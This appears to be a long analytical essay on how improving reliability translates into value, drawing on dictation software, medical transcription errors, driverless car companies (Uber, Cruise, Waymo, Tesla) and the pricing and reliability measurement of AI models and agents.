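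The forecast was wrong, at least for Google. The company said in 2016 that users spoke 20 percent of queries in its mobile app and on Android phones. Search Engine Land's *Google says 20 percent of mobile queries are voice searches* reports that Google's Eric Schmidt had said in 2010 that 25 percent of American Android searches were spoken. A decade after the 2016 figure, Google's *Q4 earnings call* put the share of queries using voice or images at nearly one in six in AI Mode, the company's conversational search. In May 2026 Digital Watch's *Google says AI Mode surpasses one billion monthly users* put the United States share at just over one in six.

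These figures cover different products and countries, so they don't form a single trend. They still show no jump, even though recognisers improved a great deal in the meantime. IBM (2017), for instance, announced a record word error rate of 5.5 percent on conversational speech, down from 6.9 percent a year earlier. The lack of a jump may be because a search is only a few words long and quick to type, so better recognition saves little time.

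Smart speakers spread well before recognisers reached 99 percent accuracy. Amazon had sold roughly 3 million Echo speakers by mid-2016, according to an estimate reported by Eadicicco, and about one in three American adults had a smart speaker by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026). Most people used them for tasks where mistakes hardly matter, such as playing a song, because they could simply ask again. In a survey described by Morris (2018), 70 percent of users played music and 64 percent asked for the weather, but only 17 percent ordered food.

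Better recognition doesn't seem to have increased smart speaker sales much further. In *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026), TechInsights forecasts that shipments will fall 6 percent in 2026, partly because of tight household budgets, a lack of new features and competition from phones.

### Dictation apps

Dictation fits Ng's forecast better. Wispr, a start-up founded in 2021, spent its first years on wearable devices and "silent speech" before releasing the dictation app Wispr Flow about two years ago. In August 2026 it raised $280 million at a valuation of $2 billion. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Wispr talks its way to a $2 billion valuation* that millions of consumers use the app, and that the company says its revenue grew more than 150 percent in each of the last four quarters.

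The company and its investors credit this growth to accuracy. According to Forerunner's *Investing in Wispr*, over 85 percent of dictations need no editing, compared with 10 percent for earlier tools. Menlo Ventures, the lead investor, had previously given a figure of over 80 percent. Both figures come from investors in the company, so neither source is neutral.

Ng's threshold is more plausible if we count whole messages instead of words. If errors are independent, the share of 20-word messages that need no fixing rises from 36 percent at 95 percent word accuracy to 82 percent at 99 percent. For that share to rise from 10 to 85 percent, word accuracy would have to rise from about 89 to 99.2 percent. Errors compound across words as they do across the steps of a long task, so even at 99 percent accuracy, nearly two out of three 100-word emails would contain an error.

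But the investors' figures measure editing rather than accuracy. A user may leave a harmless error alone or miss a serious one, and either dictation would count as unedited. Besides transcribing, the app also removes hesitations and false starts. In Forerunner's account, the writer describes changing a dinner time halfway through a message and getting a clean text with the right time.

Ng himself gave an example of this problem in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015). Someone asks a computer to call Carol at 555-1000, then says "no, wait, 1005". A recogniser with perfect accuracy would write down both numbers, and the user would still have to fix the text. Some of Wispr's growth may therefore come from better interpretation of what people mean rather than from better word accuracy.

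Accuracy varies with noise and accent, so no single figure describes it well. Ng said in Sydney that he wouldn't try speech recognition in a noisy car. In Wispr's *Our Series B, and what it means for you*, the company says that its new model, Canto, cuts the word error rate from more than 30 percent to between 5 and 10 percent in the hardest conditions, such as wind, music or a heavy accent. UC Today's *Wispr Raises $280M to Expand Voice AI Beyond Dictation* notes that the company did not disclose how it measured this. The Next Web's *Wispr raised $280mn at $2bn to argue the text box is finished* concludes that the existing product was getting more than three words in ten wrong in those conditions. That product had still attracted millions of users, presumably because most of them dictate in quieter places.

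In *Effects of WER on ASR Correction Interfaces for Mobile Text Entry*, Murad and Munteanu (2019) ran the same three messages through a speech recogniser in American and Scottish accents. The word error rate was higher in the Scottish version for two of the messages, rising from 20 to 52 percent for one and from 31 to 36 percent for the other. Ten students then corrected the transcripts. The first message took them 28 seconds in the American version and 53 in the Scottish one, but the second took less time in the Scottish version despite its higher error rate. The researchers suggest that the position of the errors matters too, because people could swipe quickly through an unbroken run of correct words.

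Habit also slows adoption. Forerunner says the median Wispr user reaches an even split between voice and keyboard in the fourth month and 72 percent voice in the fifth. These figures may leave out people who stopped using the app. Even committed users took months to change, with no comparable change in accuracy. Many people also dislike talking to a computer around other people. In the survey Morris describes, 72 percent of smart speaker owners used voice assistants in front of others, but only 29 percent of people without a speaker were comfortable doing so.

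There is no good evidence that use of dictation jumped when accuracy reached 99 percent. Dictation apps took off when recognisers were probably near that level for clear speech, but by then the apps also tidied up what people said. The revenue is also too new to show how steep the value curve is. Michael Ashley Schulman, a partner at the investment adviser Cerity Partners, warned in a comment repeated by The Next Web that such growth is easy from a small base and hard to sustain once early adopters are no longer most of the customers. Published counts of Wispr's business customers range from more than 10,000 to 100,000, perhaps because sources define a customer differently.

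### Errors in medical notes

Doctors were among the first professionals to try dictation software, and for them an error can be dangerous. Fewer than 10 percent used live dictation in 2004, according to an industry executive quoted by American Medical News (2004). An internist in Spokane, Washington, told the publication that when a colleague dictated that a patient had choked on peanuts, the software replaced "peanuts" with an anatomical word. A nurse practitioner caught the error, and the internist advised careful proofreading.

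A recogniser produces only real words, so a spellchecker won't find its mistakes. Absurd errors are easy to spot, but others make sense. A recogniser might write "fifty milligrams" for "fifteen milligrams", and both are plausible doses.

More accurate dictation software can leave more errors in the record if doctors respond by checking less. A 300-word note has about 15 wrong words at 95 percent accuracy and three at 99 percent. The English speakers in Ruan and colleagues' test removed roughly seven-eighths of the recogniser's errors. A doctor who did equally well would leave about two errors in the note at 95 percent accuracy. If the same doctor stopped proofreading when accuracy reached 99 percent, all three errors would stay in the note.

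The temptation to skip proofreading grows as errors become rarer. At 99.9 percent accuracy, a doctor who proofread every note would find no errors in three out of four. AI medical scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the whole note, make checking harder. A doctor who dictates a note knows what it should say, but one who reviews a scribe's draft has to remember the conversation, including anything the draft left out.

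A doctor who doesn't check the note saves a minute or two, but most of the risk falls on the patient, who may get the wrong dose. The clinic pays if the patient finds out, traces the injury to the note and wins compensation. For the software company, the harm is an externality unless its contract or a court makes it pay.

Clinics can still demand some kinds of safety before they buy. Wispr advertises that it complies with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and one of its founders told Garfinkle that privacy and security are the foundation of the business. This fits the prediction that a firm will invest in the safety its customers insist on. But HIPAA sets no limit on transcription errors, and a clinic can't easily tell how many errors its doctors miss.

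A safeguard against such errors would also make the product look worse. Suppose the software asks the doctor to confirm every drug name and number, these make up 3 percent of the words, and each confirmation takes five seconds. This adds 45 seconds to a 300-word note. If each correction takes 15 seconds, the doctor's speed falls from 32 to 29 words a minute at 90 percent accuracy, and from 109 to 86 at 99 percent. The doctor loses the same time in both cases, but if the company advertises words per minute, its figure falls by ten times as much with the better recogniser.

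Wispr's internal target is the share of dictations that need "nothing from you at all", so the company has an incentive to make corrections unnecessary. This doesn't show that doctors have stopped checking. A trial that measures only how much time a medical scribe saves can't show whether they have, because a doctor who skips the proofreading also saves time. To find out, researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings of the consultations, and repeat the comparison as the software improved.

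## Driverless cars: the value of removing the driver and what firms did to reach it

Wentworth guessed that a car whose driver has to keep watching the road would provide less than a tenth of the value of a driverless one. American companies now sell both kinds of driving, and their accounts allow a rough test of that guess. Crash investigations, permits and recalls provide evidence on whether the payoff also changed how carefully the companies behaved.

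### What supervised and driverless cars earn

Tesla sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and follows a route while the owner watches the road. At the start of 2026 American owners could subscribe for $99 a month, or $1,188 a year. Tesla counted about 1.1 million active users at the end of 2025. Most had bought the software outright, but if all of them had subscribed at the American price, the software would have brought in about $1.3 billion a year.

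Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, may earn a similar sum from about 4,000 cars. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the division would take in about $1.5 billion a year, or roughly $370,000 per Waymo car. Waymo's own revenue per car is lower because the division has other businesses.

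This comparison exaggerates the value of removing the driver, because a taxi carries paying passengers for much of the day while a private car is mostly parked, and a taxi with a human driver would collect fares too. The driver's wage is a better measure. If a taxi works twelve hours a day and its driver costs $20 an hour, removing the driver saves $87,600 a year, about 74 times the price of Tesla's subscription. A taxi company that installed supervised software would save none of that money, because it would still have to pay a driver.

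Waymo's valuation reflects what investors hope a much larger fleet will earn. In February 2026 they put in $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October lenders added $5 billion, as Browning reports in *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion* (2026). The February valuation is about 85 times Waymo's yearly revenue, or more than $31 million for each car on the road. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, Dimauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. By December it was discussing an employee share sale that could value it at $140 billion, according to Fóri (2026) in *Alphabet*.

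Waymo's current number of rides is uncertain. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area and scales up to about 4 million nationwide. The estimate looks too high because each of the 1,200 cars in the Bay Area would have to complete 39 rides a day, or one every 37 minutes around the clock, with no time to charge. In February, Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 1.7 million a month, though its fleet has grown since then.

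### Remote staff and hardware

Driverless cars still need people. When a Waymo car cannot determine which lane to take, it can stop and send a question to a remote worker, who picks a lane or draws a path. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that companies had mostly moved the driver out of sight rather than removed them. He said he had no inside knowledge of Waymo.

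How much this matters depends on how many cars one remote worker can look after. Take the taxi that saves $87,600 a year in driver's wages. Suppose its sensors and computers add $12,000 a year to its cost, and a remote worker costs $30 an hour for the same twelve hours a day.

| Cars per remote worker | Remote staff cost per car, per year | Saving per car, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $131,400 | −$55,800 |
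| 2 | $65,700 | $9,900 |
| 10 | $13,140 | $62,460 |
| 40 | $3,285 | $72,315 |

With one worker per car, the company would do better to keep the driver. Nearly all the gain comes between one and ten cars per worker, and going from ten to forty adds little. This value curve is steepest where cars still need help often.

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi subsidiary, removed the driver but may not have removed much of the labour. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that the company employed 1.5 operations workers for every car, and that staff assisted a car every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that the cars received remote help only 2 to 4 percent of the time. Both statements could be true, since the staff count included people who did other jobs.

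Remote help is cheap only if the car can stop safely and wait for it. If someone has to take over the steering within a second or two, the company still has to pay one driver per car.

### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the effort to reach that level of reliability a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and so on. If f is the share of attempts that fail, the number of nines is

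n = −log₁₀ f.

Karpathy's rule of thumb is that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. He estimated that his team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla. This would explain why demonstrations mislead people. Around 2014, an early Waymo car drove Karpathy around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought the product was close. But a car with only the first nine, or 90% reliability, would still complete nine trips in ten, so one perfect ride is weak evidence that a car is more reliable than that.

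If each nine takes the same amount of work, a company waits a very long time for income. Suppose each nine takes two years and customers pay little until the fifth. The company then works for ten years before it earns much. If it launches with ten times the planned failure rate, it reaches customers two years sooner. If it adds a safeguard that doubles the failure rate, for example by making the car stop too often, it loses 0.3 of a nine, which takes about seven months to recover.

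Human drivers set a high standard for safety. Americans suffer roughly one road death for every 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal outcome in 10 billion decisions, or ten nines of reliability. Most of a driverless car's failures are much less serious, because the car can often stop.

However, a car that brakes for every doubtful object will brake for plastic bags and steam, which annoys passengers and can cause rear-end collisions. If engineers make it ignore doubtful objects, the ride becomes smoother, but the car will sometimes fail to brake for a person. Better sensors and software reduce both kinds of error, but with the technology they have at any given time, engineers must accept more of one to get less of the other.

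### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

A company can see quickly whether its cars give a smooth ride. It takes much longer to find out how often they kill people. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to settle the matter. If the true death rate is r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without a death is about e^(−rm). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than r, a company must therefore drive, without a single death,

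m = ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r.

At the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to do this. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show the same for injuries.

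Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by driving them before selling them. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) quotes their abstract, which recommends regulations that adapt as the technology changes. Larger fleets have since made the necessary mileage more attainable. If each of Waymo's 4,000 cars covers 150 miles a day, together they drive 275 million miles in about fifteen months. This calculation assumes that the cars stay the same, but companies keep changing the software and using it on new kinds of road.

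Small fleets can look safe when they are not. A fleet three times as deadly per mile as the average human driver would still have about a 94 percent chance of covering its first 2 million miles without killing anyone. Customers, regulators and the company itself cannot detect such a difference from deaths alone, so they have to judge from injuries, minor crashes and near misses.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to say how cautious a company should be. Schneier describes two opposing arguments. A neurosurgeon writing in the New York Times called for rapid expansion because more than 39,000 Americans had died on the roads in the previous year. A writer who co-wrote a forthcoming book on driverless cars replied, in effect, that regulators would halt a drug trial that had killed people. Readers of Schneier's blog objected that drug trials compare deaths with and without the treatment, and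 that some patients die in both groups. They are right about how trials work, but their point helps only once someone has a reliable comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. A slow launch protects the public only while the cars might be worse than the drivers they replace. If the cars turn out to be safer, every month of delay leaves more driving to people who crash more often.

### Uber and the second of delay

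On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in 2019.

The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, switching several times. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

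The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid violent braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Hard braking slows a car by about 16 miles an hour each second, so braking throughout the wait might have brought the impact below 30 miles an hour. After the wait, the software sounded an alert but slowed the car only gently, because Uber had programmed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

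Uber also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber said that the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system working. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

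That left the operator, who had been looking at a phone for much of the trip. The NTSB named this distraction the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. A camera in the car recorded the operator, but managers rarely looked at the footage.

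Uber gave up emergency braking to make the ride smoother and a second operator to cut labour costs. The New York Times reported five days after the crash that the team hoped to offer a driverless service by the end of the year. The new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was due to visit in April, and managers wanted to give him a ride without glitches. The visit appeared in company documents as "Milestone 1: Confidence".

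However, Uber was nowhere near a car that could drive alone. Its Arizona team was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions, while Waymo was reporting about 5,600 miles in California. Companies count interventions differently, but that does not explain so large a gap. In the near term, the team stood to gain the confidence of a chief executive who could close the programme, not a driverless car. This fits the idea that pressure to show progress discourages safety, but it is poor evidence about a firm one step from its usability threshold. The NTSB attributed the failures to an inadequate safety culture and did not find that managers had weighed the money against the risk. Some of the failures, such as leaving camera footage unwatched, brought Uber almost no benefit.

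Uber halted its tests and closed its Arizona operation. Nine months later it resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh, with two operators in each car and Volvo's braking system switched on. It sold its self-driving unit less than three years after the crash. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

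### Cruise and what regulators learned

Cruise was much closer to a large payoff. On August 10, 2023, California's utilities commission allowed it to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. General Motors had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Within days of the vote, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine.

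On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and moved the car out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise told reporters about the human driver and the braking, but not about the dragging. When its staff met regulators the next day, they played a video of the crash without describing what happened after the first stop. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that poor internet connections had interrupted the video in some meetings. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly for misrepresenting the safety of its cars.

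The software error was probably an oversight rather than a deliberate trade-off. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, and the engineers had failed to foresee a person under the car. Managers made the more relevant choice afterwards, when they gave up candour to protect the company's reputation. Quinn Emanuel's investigators blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. They wrote that senior managers had fixated on correcting news reports that blamed the Cruise car for the original collision.

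Those managers had a permit worth billions to protect, and their conduct fits that motive, but the investigators did not establish it. They found no proof that employees had intended to deceive regulators and described a muddled response in which people assumed that the video would need no explanation. Cruise paid the investigators' firm, which gave the firm some reason to reach that conclusion. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and it paid a $500,000 fine.

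The larger penalty was the loss of the market. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. General Motors blamed the time and money still needed and growing competition, so the crash was not the only reason, but it delayed Cruise by more than a year while Waymo kept expanding.

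### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its fleet grew from about 600 cars in 2020 to about 2,000 in August 2025 and 4,000 in October 2026. The supply of cars did not limit this growth, since Waymo had made deals with Jaguar and Chrysler in 2018 for up to 82,000 vehicles. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo goes through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads in each new city.

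This pace could reflect caution, as Waymo says, or cost. A company that loses money on its service has little reason to expand it quickly, however safe the cars are, and Karpathy thinks poor economics explain the small fleet. The planned fivefold growth by the end of 2027 suggests Waymo now expects each new car to make money, or expects investors to cover the losses until it does. Economics could therefore explain the pace without any special concern for safety, though a company that grew slowly for safety's sake would have looked much the same from outside.

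The crash record is better evidence. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. Waymo's staff make these comparisons and choose the human benchmark, which has to allow for minor crashes that people never report. But Waymo publishes the underlying data, and the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published an earlier version covering 56.7 million miles. Injuries are common enough for a fleet of this size to show a difference that large, but deaths are so rare that the same mileage provides little evidence about them.

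Driverless cars can have a good average safety record and still fail in specific situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. ABC News notes in *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) that federal officials also opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school. In May 2026 the company paused freeway trips because its cars were driving into closed construction zones. The next month it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such cases, and it resumed freeway trips later in the year.

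The fault recurred on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. A spokesperson told KQED, in *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, that the new incidents had happened despite the corrective measures that followed those in May. Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions. Without either, these events would not appear in its crash statistics, although workers on foot were at risk.

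Waymo then suspended freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them, although the ban covers only California. This is a real sacrifice, because a taxi that avoids freeways is slower on long trips and useless for some journeys to the airport. But the national pause came after the DMV's order, and Waymo had returned to freeways after May without fixing the problem. The threat of losing a permit should produce this kind of response, so the pause is not evidence of how much Waymo would have given up without the DMV.

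### Tesla's removal of its safety monitors

Tesla took its cars from supervised to driverless service in about seven months. It launched a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). In October its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors he expected the service to run without monitors in much of Austin by the end of the year. Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. In September it started carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. A day later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, said it was evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*, 2026).

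In July, Tesla's head of AI said the fleet had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That claim depends on what counts as notable, because Tesla's reports to NHTSA list three driverless crashes a month from May to July. They list nine more in August and six in September, and one of the 24 crashes put someone in hospital. These counts come from Motorhead (2026), *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter that is strongly critical of Tesla.

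The mileage figures suggest that the fleet had more crashes because it drove much more. Crashes appear to have grown more slowly than miles, although Motorhead argues the opposite. The fleet had driven nearly 2 million driverless miles by the end of September, about 1.6 million of them after the July statement. If the July and September totals count the same thing, the cars crashed about once every 42,000 to 63,000 miles before the statement, depending on whether July's crashes belong in that period, and about once every 90,000 to 110,000 miles afterwards.

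None of these rates can be compared directly with those of human drivers, because companies must report small bumps that a person would never mention to the police, and the other driver may be at fault. Two million miles are also too few to show that Tesla's cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. By Kalra and Paddock's method, that would take almost twice as many miles without one injury. Tesla removed the monitors long before it could have learned from driverless miles whether the cars were safe enough, though it also had data from supervised driving and from the months with monitors. During those months, the taxis had 19 crashes, two of them with injuries.

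Tesla had not fully removed the driver either. Remote operators were steering the taxis in five of the crashes, three of them after January 22. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed on its own before the operator took over. Motorhead found no remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company. Remote driving needs one person for each car in trouble, so it is an expensive way to handle rare cases, and it is risky when the connection is poor. The newer Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months or so, according to a count by the website Electrek that Loynds repeats in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026). A crash rate cannot be calculated without the Cybercab's mileage.

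When Tesla removed the monitors, it gave up people who could stop its cars. It saved the wages of a few dozen monitors, a trivial amount for a company of its size. The larger reward was showing that its cars could drive alone. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders had approved a pay plan that could give Musk stock worth about $1 trillion. One of the plan's targets was a million driverless taxis in service, which Tesla could not reach with monitors in its cars.

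Musk's public deadlines, the pay plan and the early removal of monitors fit the prediction that a steep payoff discourages safety, but they do not prove it. Tesla missed Musk's deadline by three weeks and at first removed monitors from only some of its cars, which suggests that somebody was applying a standard. Engineers may have believed that the cars were ready. Internal test results from January would show whether Tesla had set a safety target in advance and whether the cars met it, but Tesla has not published them.

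### When the risk of closure makes firms careful

In this industry, safety is most of what the customer buys. Passengers cannot take the wheel, and a city can withdraw a company's access to its streets overnight. A company should become more careful as it becomes more valuable, because it has more to lose. At the February valuation, each extra percentage point in the chance of a crash that closes its market costs Waymo's owners $1.26 billion on average, almost as much as a year of its division's revenue. They should therefore accept a delay of close to a year in that revenue to avoid one point of risk. Waymo's staged launches and its national freeway pause fit this reasoning.

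By the same arithmetic, Uber's team had much less reason to be careful. Their programme had no paying passengers to lose and faced closure anyway if it failed to impress the chief executive. When a project will be closed unless it makes quick progress, its managers lose little by taking risks with it. The crash also put the rest of Uber at little risk, because its ride-hailing business relied on human drivers.

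Cruise was not cautious, even though it had a great deal to lose. The fear of losing a permit gives a company reason to prevent crashes, but once one has happened, it also gives the company reason to keep quiet about the worst part. Cruise's managers would have done better to tell the DMV everything on the first day, but they could not be sure at the time that they would keep the permit if they did.

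A strict regulator can keep a company out of one state without making it more careful in another. Tesla could choose where to launch its driverless cars. California requires separate permits before a company can offer paid rides without a driver, and Tesla does not have them, although Waymo does. Tesla launched in Texas, which had no comparable permit when the service began.

Regulators can punish only what they find out about. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, which is how Tesla's numbers became public. But two of the five reports on crashes under remote control left the operator out of the field meant for that information and mentioned the remote driver only in the written description. The freeway incidents that led to Waymo's ban involved no crashes, and one became widely known because another driver was filming.

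## AI models and agents: how much customers pay for slightly better performance

A driverless taxi does one job, so its maker can say roughly how reliable it has to be. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sell general AI models for thousands of jobs, from translating menus to writing software, and a model may be good enough for some jobs years before it is useful for others. Evidence on what customers will pay for a slightly better model comes mostly from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one account and pay by the token, a fragment of a word. OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use, and its customers are more technical than most.

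### What a higher score costs

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares the prices of 152 models with their scores on the Intelligence Index, which combines eight tests chosen by the firm Artificial Analysis. In December 2025, each extra point on the index was associated with a price about 3.9 percent higher. At that rate, a ten-point difference corresponds to a 48 percent higher price. The paper reports no score at which prices suddenly jump, but prices vary so widely that such a jump could go undetected. Models with the same score can differ in price a hundredfold, and the score alone explains only a tenth of the variation in price. Much of the rest depends on whether a model is open, meaning that anyone can download it. Open models cost almost 90 percent less than closed ones with the same score.

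Prices are an imperfect guide to the value curve. A customer who would have paid $1,000 for a task may pay 50 cents because several developers compete to do it, so a model could become far more valuable to its users without any jump in its price. Index points also aren't equal units, so going from 60 to 61 may matter more or less to a customer than going from 20 to 21.

The price gap between the best models and those just behind them is larger than the average suggests. *The AI Colander* (2026), an investor's blog post, cites Artificial Analysis figures for July 2026. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored close to 60, while Grok 4.5 scored 54 and cost 31 cents a task, a saving of 60 percent. That saving implies that the stronger model cost about 78 cents a task, or 47 cents more for about six more points.

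If the stronger model failed five fewer times in every hundred tasks, it would be worth the extra 47 cents per task only if each failure cost the customer more than about $9. A shop that uses AI to tag product photos loses a few cents when a tag is wrong, so it should use the cheaper model. A software company that loses half an hour of an engineer's time with each failure should pay for the better one. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts the same split from a mathematical model, in which low-value users move to cheap open models and high-value users stay with premium ones.

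### Whether customers stay

If most of the market became available at a single level of performance, total use should jump when a model first reached that level. Demirer and colleagues looked for such jumps in OpenRouter's 2025 records and found that most major releases did not visibly change the upward trend in total use. The exception was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, whose selling points were speed and a low price.

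The releases moved customers between models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not among the most capable, seems to have attracted new use without taking it from other models. In a preliminary study, *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) had already noticed this difference between releases and found that use of a new model stabilizes within weeks.

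With some models, a group of the first users stays much longer than those who come later. About 40 percent of the OpenRouter customers who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month. Other models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, never gained such a group. One explanation is that the loyal customers had a job no earlier model could do, built their software around the first model that could, and then had little reason to switch. A capability threshold for a particular task would produce this pattern. But people who try a model in its first weeks may also be more committed developers than later users, and so would stay longer anyway.

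Customers are not very loyal to developers either. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), which draws on payments by more than 70,000 businesses, reports that Anthropic's share of American business users rose by 21.8 percentage points between January and July, overtaking OpenAI's. Of the businesses that paid either company, 52 percent paid both. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that the average OpenRouter account uses more than five models and that seven in ten use at least two providers.

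Microsoft's records for its Azure cloud service seem to contradict this. Demirer and colleagues found that slightly more than half of Azure's business customers used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, and most of the others used one model for over 90 percent of their work. The figures are easier to reconcile if firms keep several accounts but rely on one model at a time. A customer who replaces each model with its successor could also use five models over two years without ever needing two at once.

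Price sensitivity is harder to measure because better models usually cost more. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model. A 1 percent lower price was associated with about 1.1 percent more use. That is a weak response for identical software, although the hosts differ in speed and OpenRouter automatically chooses the host for some requests. The estimate also doesn't show how customers would respond to a better model at the same price. The evidence for closed models is even weaker. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examines market shares after developers changed the prices of these models, but the shares had already begun to move in the month before.

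### Measuring the reliability of agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Developers usually report how often an agent succeeds on average. A customer who wants to leave it unsupervised needs to know more, including whether it will succeed again on the same task and how bad its failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to define twelve measures of reliability, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

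To measure consistency, they ran each task five times. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its score for getting the same outcome each time is

C = (2p − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and one that succeeds four times scores 0.36. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because the measure ignores whether the consistent result is a good one.

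Robustness is the agent's success rate under a disturbance divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. If rewording the instructions cuts success from 80 to 60 percent, the score is 0.75. For predictability, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was and subtracted the average squared error from 1. An agent that claims 90 percent confidence loses 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of the breach. The researchers leave safety out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1 percent would still score highly.

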